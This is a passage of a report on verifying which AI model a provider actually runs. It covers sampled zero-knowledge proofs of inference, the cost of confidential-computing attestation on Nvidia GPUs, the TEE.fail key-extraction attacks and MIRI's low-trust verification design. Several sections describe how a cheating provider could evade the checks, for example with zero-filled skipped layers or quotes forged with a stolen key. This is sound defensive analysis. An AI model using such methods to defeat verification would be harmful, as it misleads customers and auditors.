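The limits have to be wide enough to accept results from an honest provider's hardware and narrow enough to catch cheating. On five models with up to 30 billion weights, Song found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of computation. But on Qwen3-0.6B, a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, pushed 2,268 of 3,024 results from two operations outside the limits while the model was reading prompts, some by a factor of 31. An honest provider who left the setting on could not prove its replies. In another test, changing this setting and using more precise final scores slowed the server by 1.2% to 2.7%.

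Hidden prompts are part of the identifier, so the provider can't secretly change one. It can change a prompt without committing to the weights again, but it has to publish a new identifier. Song makes prompt updates and weight updates look the same from the outside, to avoid revealing which has changed. An evaluator who sees a new identifier therefore can't tell whether earlier test results still apply to the weights.

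The first version of the system rejects requests in which the user chooses the sampling settings or asks for log probabilities. It also doesn't cover text that a second model adds, such as a summary of hidden reasoning, unless the provider commits to that model separately.

### How many samples are enough

Song divides the work into three pools: the computation for the prompt, the computation for the reply and the choice of each token. One combined pool would be easy to exploit. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply accounts for about 5% of the computation, so a provider could write the whole reply with a cheaper model and about 95% of the pool would still be correct.

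If a share *s* of a pool is wrong, one random draw misses the errors with probability 1 − *s*, and *k* draws all miss them with probability (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. Since the draws come from a hash of the provider's own data, a dishonest provider can make small changes and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and requires the overall chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Half of this allowance goes to the sampling, so the number of draws must satisfy

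2⁶⁴ × (1 − *s*)*ᵏ* ≤ 2⁻⁴¹

When *s* is one half, this gives 105 draws, or 315 for the three pools. Lower thresholds require many more:

| Share of a pool that must be wrong for the guarantee to apply | Draws per pool | Total draws | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

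Under the default guarantee, a provider could therefore skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply, and the statement that the proof supports would still be true.

Song's claim that the provider would still be accepted seems too pessimistic about the check itself. The proof fails if any of the drawn pieces is bad. If 10% of a pool is wrong, the chance that 105 draws all miss the errors is 0.9¹⁰⁵, or about one in 64,000. At 1%, it is about one in three. The guarantee covers only pools that are at least 50% wrong because it has to hold against an opponent who can retry 2⁶⁴ times. By the same formula, an opponent with that many attempts could expect to get away with errors in about a third of a pool, but few providers would go to that trouble to save money on inference.

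An auditor can limit retries by supplying the random numbers. The provider sends a hash of its record when the reply ends, and the auditor then releases an unpredictable seed. For this version, Song reduces the draws to 51 per pool, or 153 in total, but the guarantee is weaker, allowing for 2³⁰ attempts and about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

### Cheating within the rounding limits

The sampling arithmetic assumes that a provider who saves computation leaves detectable errors. Song tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights. Substituting another model made all of the computation count as wrong, and so did reducing the weights to 4 bits.

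Skipping layers was harder to catch. A provider could leave out every second layer and record zeros as the inputs to the missing operations. Zero multiplied by any weight is zero, so these operations passed the check. This saved 38% of the computation, but the original accounting marked only 0.011% of it as wrong. Song raised the figure to 98.7% by also counting a piece as wrong if something it depends on, up to three steps back, is wrong. However, Song's later, complete 315-draw proof looked back only one step.

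Song excludes some methods of cheating. In one, a provider computes the early part of a long conversation for only the first few layers and fills in the rest with zeros. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of processing the prompt while only 4% of the computation counts as wrong. In another, the provider ignores the parts of a long text that receive the least attention. The resulting errors are smaller than ordinary rounding errors. In tests on Qwen3-4B with about 32,000 tokens, a cheater who knew exactly which parts to ignore could have saved 52% to 55% of the computation. Recording one more number per step reduced the possible saving to between 33% and 37%. Song recommends publishing the possible saving for each length of text.

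### The models FlashProve-Next has proved

Song has produced complete proofs only for small models:

| Model | Draws | Time to produce the proof | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, seed from a hash | 315 | 3,878 seconds | 150 MB | 12.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, seed from an auditor | 153 | 570 seconds | 8 MiB | 10.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 273 seconds | 8 MiB | 7.2 seconds |

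The first proof covered a reply with ten visible tokens. The model also processed an 11-token hidden prompt, a 15-token question and 116 tokens of hidden reasoning. Producing the proof took about 1,000 times as long as running the model. The second proof took about 103 times as long as running the model, but it used both a faster GPU and a newer proof method. Song has not yet proved that the newer method keeps everything secret.

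The setup proof for the small model took about an hour, while FlashProve took 39 minutes to commit to a model with more than 600 times as many weights.

The Qwen3-4B result shows that the software can handle a model with four billion weights, but the proof gives little assurance. It uses six draws, two per pool, so a provider who got half of one pool wrong would escape detection one time in four. Song also ran part of the system on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, but that test was not a proof of inference because it revealed some of the weights and didn't connect the recorded computation to the reply.

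In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B, Song tried 13 kinds of forgery, including 4-bit weights, skipped layers, a shortened context and an altered hidden prompt. The checking software rejected all 13 and accepted the honest reply. The test used 12 draws, and Song wrote both the attacks and the defence.

### Proofs compared with trusted hardware

| | TEE attestation | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
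| Main party or component to trust | Chip maker | Cryptography and checking software | Cryptography and checking software |
| Cost while serving | 3% to 15% lower throughput in one H100 test that Song cites | None reported | 1% to 13% lower throughput in tests on Qwen3-4B |
| Cost of each proof | Almost none | 72 to 94 times prefill | About 103 times inference, for a model with 0.6 billion weights |
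| Number format | Covered if the measurement includes the serving software and settings | Proves a whole-number version | Covered, within rounding limits |
| Hidden system prompt | Covered if measured | Not covered | Covered |
| Largest model in a complete test | Commercial services run models with hundreds of billions of weights | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | 0.6 billion weights |

Someone who extracted the signing key from a TEE's chip could forge its quotes. Song's analysis of FlashProve-Next assumes that the provider knows every secret in the system, so a stolen key wouldn't help forge a proof. In both proof systems, customers still depend on somebody to say which model the commitment represents. They also depend on the software that checks the proofs, which far fewer people have examined than the common encryption programs.

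Gateways matter less with proofs than with TEEs. A TEE customer has to follow the evidence through every machine between the request and the weights, whereas a proof covers only the request, the reply and the commitment. A reseller can therefore pass the proof on, and the customer can check it against the commitment the developer published. A reseller that has swapped the model has no valid proof to pass on, and if it has added instructions to the request, the proof won't match the text the customer sent.

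But a proof doesn't show where or when the computation happened. A provider could generate a reply on one machine and prove it on another. As with fingerprints, the provider could also draft the text with a small model and then run the large one over it. Song doesn't count this as cheating if the committed model would have chosen every token. Someone who needs to know which machine handled a confidential prompt still needs attestation.

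TEEs require far less computation than proofs, and they can already cover long conversations and large models. Proofs may be practical for a sample of replies. Song suggests that a provider commit to the record of every reply and prove at most 1% of them. If a proof takes about 100 times as much computation as inference, proving 1% of replies would roughly double the provider's total computation. If an auditor picks the replies at random after the provider has committed to them, 44 proofs give a 99% chance of catching a provider who cheats on one reply in ten. At a 1% sampling rate, that takes about 4,400 replies, which a busy endpoint can produce in minutes. If the provider cheats on only one reply in a thousand, a 99% chance of detection takes about 4,600 proofs.

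## The cost of attested inference up to frontier scale

Proving a reply with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as reading the same text. The overhead usually quoted for TEEs is far smaller, at a few percent, but that figure holds only under certain conditions. Attestation itself adds little overhead because a machine normally does it once, at start-up, and according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* it adds no delay to individual requests. But for the evidence to cover the GPU, the GPU has to run in confidential mode, which slows the traffic in and out of it. In published tests, the loss of speed ranges from nothing measurable to more than half, depending mostly on the serving software.

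### One server, with protection on and off

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of where time is spent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, the company that ties decryption keys to single containers, and the company has a commercial interest in reporting low overhead.

They used one server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode switched on, then again with both off. Both runs used the same GPUs and disks, so the difference in speed is the combined effect of protecting the processors and the GPUs. They also rebooted the server between runs, because an early test without a reboot had shown a 16% loss of speed on a workload whose true loss was 2%.

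| Workload | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard version of the serving program SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The training range leaves out one of their three set-ups. When they trained a 41-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers, each step took 24% longer.

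The 1.5% and 3% figures apply to prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 2,048, with 32 requests running at once. The loss is larger for shorter replies. On eight GPUs it was 7% for 1,024-token replies, 10% for 512 and 14% for 256, so a service that mostly gives short answers should expect a loss closer to 10% than to 3%. Individual results are also uncertain by a few percentage points. Two single runs at the same 2,048-token setting gave 1.1% and 4.8%, so Asad and Grunseid repeated the test five times in each mode, in two sessions, and got medians of 2.8% and 3.6%.

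Confidential mode did not raise power use, and it took only 700 megabytes of each GPU's memory, out of about 183 gigabytes.

### The cost of each command

The processor drives a GPU by sending it commands, each of which typically starts one computation. Confidential mode encrypts the channel that carries them. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on.

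To see how this adds up, they wrote a small program that imitates a language model producing one token for each of eight requests. It runs five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers, plus a final one, for a total of 181 commands. They timed it with the processor sending every command separately, and again with the GPU replaying a stored recording of the whole sequence, called a graph, on a single command.

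| How the commands reach the GPU | Protection off | Protection on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

Protection made the step take 2.4 times as long with separate commands but only 3.6% longer with the graph, so the arithmetic on the GPU can account for very little of the slowdown.

The time per command explains only part of the gap, however. At 12 microseconds each, the 181 commands account for 2,172 of the 3,714 microseconds, or 58%, leaving 1,542 unexplained. The step also copies the chosen tokens back to the processor, but this took about 5 microseconds in a smaller version of the test. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds as a floor, because they measured about 31 per command when all eight GPUs formed one protected group. The full gap equals 20.5 microseconds per command,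 which is between those two values, but they ran the imitation program on a single GPU, so the higher figure doesn't directly apply.

They then compared this account with a real server, running a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in vLLM with eight requests at a time. The server produced 1,772 tokens a second unprotected and 1,179 protected, so each step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. Dividing the 2.28-millisecond difference by 12 microseconds gives roughly 185 to 190 commands. They count this as confirmation, because vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer and so still sends about 185 commands. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because almost the same number of commands added 3.7 milliseconds in the imitation program.

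### Small copies and blocked schedulers

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) instead attributes the slowdown to small copies from the processor's memory to the GPU. Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, tested vLLM on Nvidia's newer B300 and found that sending commands one at a time slowed the protected and unprotected machines equally. Copies that used freshly reserved memory took 32 microseconds unprotected and 1,389 protected, and 1,138 of these copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. vLLM makes about six such copies per step.

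A third group, Verma and Drean (2026) of Tinfoil, found that commands do become slower. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, they measured a rise from 7.4 to 26 microseconds per command on B300s. The three groups used different servers, and Yin and Wang used an earlier driver than the other two, which may explain part of the disagreement. Nobody has yet run all the tests on one machine.

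All three also attribute some of the slowdown to copying the chosen tokens from the GPU to the processor after each step. A server normally starts the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy makes the program wait, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid saw this with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on standard SGLang. With 64 requests running, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and throughput fell by 39%.

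The usual remedy is to have a separate thread do the waiting. With this change and others that Nvidia contributed to SGLang, Asad and Grunseid measured losses between −0.2% and 0.6% on a 72-billion-weight model as they raised the number of simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and reply length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. One of the other changes replaces a timer that confidential mode restricts to prevent timing attacks. Without the replacement, the software chooses its GPU routines based on faulty measurements.

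Yin and Wang recovered part of the lost throughput by switching off the vLLM option that overlaps the steps. On one model, this raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 for the unprotected server with its normal settings.

These software choices greatly affect cost. A provider that loses 3% of its throughput needs about 3% more GPUs to serve the same customers, while one that loses 39% needs 64% more.

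### Traffic between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results after each layer. On Blackwell systems, confidential mode encrypts this traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured a drop in throughput from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second when four GPUs combined results. They summarise this as a 10% loss, although the figures show a 16% drop. The delay for a short message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

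Encryption may not be the main reason for the delay. Verma and Drean found that each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, even though Hopper doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs. They attribute the delay to set-up work in Nvidia's firmware, which outsiders can't inspect. Blackwell's confidential mode also disables a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up partial results, so the GPUs must do the adding themselves.

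Sending more requests at once spreads the overhead of commands over more tokens, but it also increases traffic between GPUs. A provider can reduce that traffic by splitting the model across fewer GPUs. For the 229-billion-weight model, which uses only 6 billion weights per token, Asad and Grunseid halved the loss by moving from eight GPUs to four and kept 94% of the throughput. A provider can also keep attention layers whole. When Asad and Grunseid sliced them, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On a different model, with whole attention layers on each GPU, the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%.

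Verma and Drean tested a larger split with less favourable software, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 across eight B300s with standard vLLM. The wait between tokens rose by 118% for a single request with a short prompt and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. With Nvidia's own serving engine, TRT-LLM, on the same hardware, the increase was as low as about 1%.

Some common speedups also become much less effective. In speculative decoding, the server predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, which requires extra exchanges between processor and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the loss on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

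### Other results, old and new

Nvidia tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 server with patched SGLang. Nvidia advertises 98% of unprotected performance, but across the 14 settings in its results, the performance loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged 3.9%. The table compares the four Blackwell studies.

| Study | GPU | Standard software | Tuned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 34% to 39% lower throughput on SGLang | Under 1% on one GPU, about 3% on eight |
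| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13% to 28% lower throughput on vLLM | About 9% lower |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | 49% to 118% longer wait between tokens on vLLM, with eight GPUs | About 1% longer at best |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Not reported | 1.0% to 7.5% lower throughput |

All four come from companies that sell confidential computing or services built on it. Two of the companies, Phala and Tinfoil, nevertheless published large performance losses. Most of the B300 results by Yin and Wang and by Verma and Drean come from single runs, so they are better evidence for large effects than for small ones.

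Throughput measured under a light load can understate the overhead of attested inference. Yin and Wang measured only a 1.1% loss when requests arrived slowly enough for the server to keep up, because the arrival rate then determined throughput.

Older results for the Hopper generation are now mainly of historical interest. The Berkeley researchers who found software-only audits unreliable timed an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 GPU. Confidential mode cut throughput by 15% for a single request (from 117 to 99 tokens a second) but by only 3% for 64 requests (from 971 to 943). The wait for the first token grew by 9% for a single request and 16% for 64. On one H200, Verma and Drean measured an 8% loss for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-weight one.

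Newer GPUs have not reduced the relative performance loss. For busy servers, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on Hopper and 25% to 30% on Blackwell. Yin and Wang explain that the faster GPU shortens the computation, but the encrypted copies take as long as before. The next generation could therefore lose an even larger share of its performance unless its designers also speed up the path to the processor.

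### Loading the weights

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long it takes to attest a machine or start a protected virtual machine. Others have measured weight loading, which is slower in confidential mode because every byte of the weights has to cross the encrypted path once. Asad and Grunseid recorded about 10 gigabytes a second on that path for large transfers in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 on an unprotected machine.

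With vLLM's default loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B into a protected B300. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by loading over eight parallel channels that they had prepared in advance. The shorter time applies when the files are already in the server's memory or on fast storage. It does not include a Modelwrap disk check, which increases reading time by up to 80%.

Loading can stay practical as models grow because each GPU has its own encrypted path. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes about 13 seconds. At 3.5 gigabytes a second it takes about 36 seconds, provided the disks can supply data that fast.

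### Models that outgrow one server

In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* described confidential computing as typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training or inference with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Asad discussed this problem and possible near-term solutions there.

Nvidia supports confidential mode across at most eight Blackwell GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, and eight B300s have about 2.3. The weights share this memory with the KV cache for every conversation in progress, so a model with three terabytes of weights needs more than one server.

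Connections between servers are much slower in confidential mode. Large deployments normally let a network card read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must travel from one GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU. The first and last legs run at around 10 gigabytes a second. By contrast, Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes a second between two B300s inside one protected machine.

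How much this matters depends on where the provider splits the model. Suppose one server computes the first half of the layers and sends 10,000 16-bit numbers per token to another server, which computes the second half. With 128 requests in progress, 2.6 megabytes pass between the servers at every step. Encrypted copying at about 8 gigabytes a second would take 0.3 milliseconds at each end, compared with the 20 to 30 milliseconds that Yin and Wang's servers took per step with that many requests. This rough estimate ignores network time, but it suggests that such a split could work for writing replies. A 32,000-token prompt would send 640 megabytes between the servers, which would add more than a tenth of a second. Splitting each layer across both servers would be far worse, because partial results would have to pass between them after every layer.

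Many large services also process prompts on one group of servers and generate replies on another, and must move the KV cache between the two. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder under confidential mode but did not test it.

Splitting a model across GPUs also leaves a gap in the evidence. On a B300 server, the cloud operator runs the software that connects the GPUs and sets the routes between them. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can verify the virtual machine, the GPUs and the health of the connections, but not the operator's software or its routing tables.

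### Rack-scale hardware since May

Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, partly answers the workshop's objection. It joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and Nvidia states that its confidential computing covers the whole rack. If each GPU has about as much memory as a B300, a rack can hold roughly 20 terabytes. A model of several terabytes would then fit inside one protected system, and its intermediate results would not have to take the slower path through the CPUs.

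Customers can already rent these racks. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported their arrival at CoreWeave on October 1, and the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported general availability at Oracle on October 27. A rented rack may not have its confidential mode switched on, and a provider may not pass the attestation evidence on to its own customers.

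The speed of a protected rack is also uncertain. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes performance on Rubin as comparable to that of unencrypted models. According to Verma and Drean, NVIDIA's technical brief claimed "nearly identical throughput" for Blackwell without publishing supporting measurements. Their own tests showed that throughput depended heavily on the software. None of the four studies above tested more than eight GPUs, and splitting a model across 72 could require many more exchanges between them per token.

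Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal on October 21. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, it uses hardware isolation and attestation to protect the model and data when developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. Like key release, this mainly assures the developer, not its customers.

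Apple's expansion into Google's data centres is the most prominent deployment of Nvidia's confidential mode, but Apple hasn't published the models' size or speed. Frontier services also run on a much larger scale than any of these tests. The Oracle cluster on which OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra has more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. In servers of eight, they would make up at least 12,500 machines to attest. Each machine can produce its evidence independently, so the work per machine wouldn't grow as the fleet did, but the operator would have to keep the software on all of them matched to published reference values.

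### Which chips can attest

All the speeds above are for Nvidia GPUs, and providers also serve models on other chips.

| Chip | Largest protected group | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs, all assigned to one customer | GPU attestation; links between GPUs are unencrypted |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | GPU attestation; encrypted links, but unattested routing software |
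| Nvidia Rubin (NVL72) | 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia | GPU attestation extended to the rack |
| Google TPU | Google has published no comparable figure for Private AI Compute | At the first release, an auditor's review, with more attestation planned |
| Amazon Trainium | Unknown | Nvidia's attestation doesn't apply |

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves do support attestation, but they can run models only on the CPU.

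This matters for closed models because a developer may run one model on several kinds of chip. Anthropic's 2025 faults, for example, affected Claude on TPUs while other requests ran elsewhere. If only the Nvidia servers can attest, a customer who wants attestation must either accept a smaller pool of machines or go without it whenever the router picks a different chip. The blogger elsiejang1 similarly argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model's weights are only as secure against theft as the least secure chip and data centre that hold them.

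## Checking a party that owns the hardware

A customer who uses confidential computing on a rented server still trusts the cloud company not to take the machine apart. A developer that runs its own data centres, or a government that controls every company on its territory, can take the machine apart itself. When that party is the one being checked, it owns the machine that produces the evidence and can practise on identical machines for as long as it likes.

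*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes a weakness in attestation when the party being checked owns the hardware. A quote certifies the processor's model, its firmware version and the software it started with, but not where the processor is. The vendors assume that it is in a trustworthy data centre.

### Attestation keys taken from current servers

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from recent server processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), they broke both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and in some cases obtained the keys that sign attestation quotes from fully updated, trusted machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack affects its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Two related attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM,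 worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

The TEE.fail researchers needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, and they think hobbyists could do the same. A company or a state could easily afford this but may lack the access. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers the Battering RAM researchers had in mind were rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement, and people who handle memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. A developer with its own data centre already has this access. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

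Whoever holds a machine's attestation key can sign a quote containing any measurement. If an endpoint uses Modelwrap, the expected measurement commits the machine to the advertised weights. But a provider with an extracted key could sign a quote with that measurement and the caller's nonce while an unprotected server ran a different model. The client's checks of the certificate chain, nonce and measurement would all pass. SecurityWeek reports that the extracted keys could also defeat Nvidia's confidential mode for GPUs, allowing AI workloads to run without any TEE protection.

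An operator might use one stolen key to sign quotes for a whole fleet, but every quote would be traceable to the same processor. A registry that collected quotes from many callers could detect this, though a single caller wouldn't notice it.

Intel replied that the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. However, in December 2025 AMD released fixes for another attack that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that attack out of scope too. Nvidia's public position on TEE.fail is less clear, but its confidential mode requires a host processor with TDX or SEV, so in practice it is subject to the limits that Intel and AMD set.

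After WireTap, Intel recommended keeping servers in secure places and using cloud providers with their own physical security, according to The Hacker News (2025). This advice is sensible for a tenant but doesn't help someone who suspects the hardware's owner.

Some attacks don't require opening the server. Tom's Hardware reports that a flaw in AMD's processors let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD can't call this attack out of scope, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile host.

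### Revocation, location and enclosures

A chip maker can revoke a leaked key, and clients that check the revocation lists will then reject quotes signed with it. But the maker has to learn of the leak first, and an owner who extracts a key from its own server has no reason to report it. The maker could instead revoke the keys of every affected processor, but this would lock out honest operators too, and new keys on the same hardware would be open to the same attack.

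Evidence of a machine's location helps when the suspect rents its servers. Suppose a small company serves an open-weight model from Google's cloud. Google publishes a registry of its confidential hosts, according to Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for cryptocurrency trading. A client can look up the processor's identifier from a TDX quote in that registry to check whether the machine belongs to Google. If so, the small company has probably never touched the machine, and would need help from Google's staff to extract the key.

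Any hosting company could adopt Intel's more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). As Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe it, a server generates an identity when the company installs it, and the company signs a token that lists the identity in its inventory. The processor includes the identity in each quote, so a client can compare it with the one in the token. A second method, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), also collects evidence about the host's software. It uses a separate security chip as a second root of trust. Apple also requires two roots of trust for its servers in Google's data centres.

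Both methods depend on the hosting company being honest. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the paper that introduced DCEA, treats the data centre as a neutral third party that wouldn't risk its reputation by tampering with servers. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that a dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine elsewhere, and the machine would keep passing the POE check until its token expired or the operator updated its records. If the developer being checked owns the data centre, it is vouching for the location of its own machines.

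Enclosures address physical tampering by the owner more directly. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that it has been opened, while a tamper-proof one is meant to prevent tampering. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* saw a need for such enclosures because confidential computing offers little protection against sophisticated physical attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, proposes extending attestation to a whole data centre and adding verifiable access control and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could consult. A seal is useful only if somebody independent of the owner inspects it, and it can't reveal tampering that happened before it was applied.

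### MIRI's proposal for low-trust verification

A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, studies how rival states could check each other's AI use. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design that doesn't require a chip both sides trust. The paper is a working draft open to corrections, and nobody has built the whole system.

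The draft describes a hypothetical agreement between governments such as those of the United States and China. The agreement might require the parties to register every model, run only approved ones, and prevent banned uses. Cankaya calls the side that owns the hardware the prover and the side that checks it the verifier. In the worst case, each is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. The prover wants to break the rules without being noticed, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's weights, code and data.

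Cankaya aims to deter cheating rather than make it impossible. Both sides want to keep any cheating of their own secret, and a single failure to hide it is enough to get caught. The system therefore has to make detection likely enough, and its consequences serious enough, to outweigh the gain from cheating.

| Device | Who relies on it | How the other side protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| The prover's AI servers | The prover | The verifier records the traffic that enters and leaves |
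| Network taps, which copy and hash that traffic | The verifier | The prover sees everything the taps send out and recomputes the hashes |
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both | Either side can inspect them, because they contain no digital logic |
| Computers that evaluate the evidence | Each side relies on its own set, and a third party supplies another | No result leaves until the sets agree |
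| Fast AI chips that replay the work | Nobody | A small trusted device gives them the inputs, withholds the claimed output and makes the comparison itself |

An optical splitter is little more than fused glass fibres, so no one can hide a program in it. The AI chips in the last row can't be programmed to fake a match because they never receive the prover's claimed answer.

The design also needs people on site. Guards, cameras or sensors monitor who enters and what they touch, and inspectors check a random selection of devices. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build hardware that can withstand a state without this kind of monitoring.

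### Recording traffic and sampling it for replay

The proposal commits the prover before anyone decides what to check:

1. Under the rules Cankaya suggests, the prover gives an independent body a commitment to every model, including the versions saved during training.
2. The verifier installs taps on the links between a group of servers and the outside world. A group might contain a few hundred AI chips.
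3. The taps hash everything that crosses the link, without interpreting it. Both sides receive and store the hashes.
4. The prover keeps the original data, or the means to regenerate it exactly. It also writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which request.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching data into an isolated evaluation room inside its own data centre.
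6. Each set of computers there checks the data against the hashes, replays the computation and screens it against the rules.
7. If the sets agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. When there is no problem, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

The prompts and weights never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The verifier can also examine old records with newer software, so a cheater has to guess what future tests will look for.

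Cankaya puts the taps where prompts and replies pass. The connections between GPUs carry far more data, mostly intermediate numbers that mean little on their own. Storing everything from a tap on those connections, or on the network between servers, would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods from the research organisation RAND.

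As with FlashProve-Next's sampled proofs, the chance of catching a cheater depends on the number of checks. If 300 random checks all pass, that gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of requests were bad, whether the fleet handled a million requests or a billion.

Cankaya gives an example that replaces the evaluation room with zero-knowledge proofs. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day. With an older proof system and a 13-billion-weight model, 100 more GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day, or one in every 1.6 million. If there were no failures in a day, we could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

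Almost five million bad requests a day could still go undetected, but repeating the checks daily makes detection more likely. A cheater who kept to 170,000 bad requests a day, or one in 100,000, would have about a 10% chance of being caught on any one day and a 96% chance over a month. These figures assume that the screening identifies every violation among the requests it checks, which is much easier for an unregistered model than for a banned use of an approved one.

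The example's estimate of the proving cost already looks too high. Cankaya assumes that each GPU produces 108 proofs a day. At FlashProve's batch speed, one H100 could produce about 9,400 a day, though each would cover 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048.

### When a replay doesn't match

Cankaya separates three kinds of failure:

- The prover can't supply the data behind a hash, or supplies data that doesn't match it. The prover has failed the check outright.
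- The data match, but the replay gives a different output. The prover may have run something else or misreported its settings, or there may be a technical fault. An investigation follows.
- The evaluating computers disagree with each other. No verdict leaves the room, and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation.

A failed match doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a flipped bit or a bug in the evaluation software. The system won't deter cheating if the prover can always blame a malfunction, and the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

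The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on a series of steps for investigating an alarm, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of either error or malice. They also have to test the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary false alarms look like. The draft doesn't specify the steps, partly because they are a political matter. The gap is serious because a state that receives an alarm has to decide whether to keep honouring the agreement during the investigation.

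### Hidden backdoors in the chips

Baker and colleagues consider a wider range of methods than Cankaya does. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that sign records of their own work | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker or operator |
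| Network taps | Devices that copy data passing between chips | The most thorough version requires redesigning hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, combined with replay | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | A small, loyal group could keep a secret |
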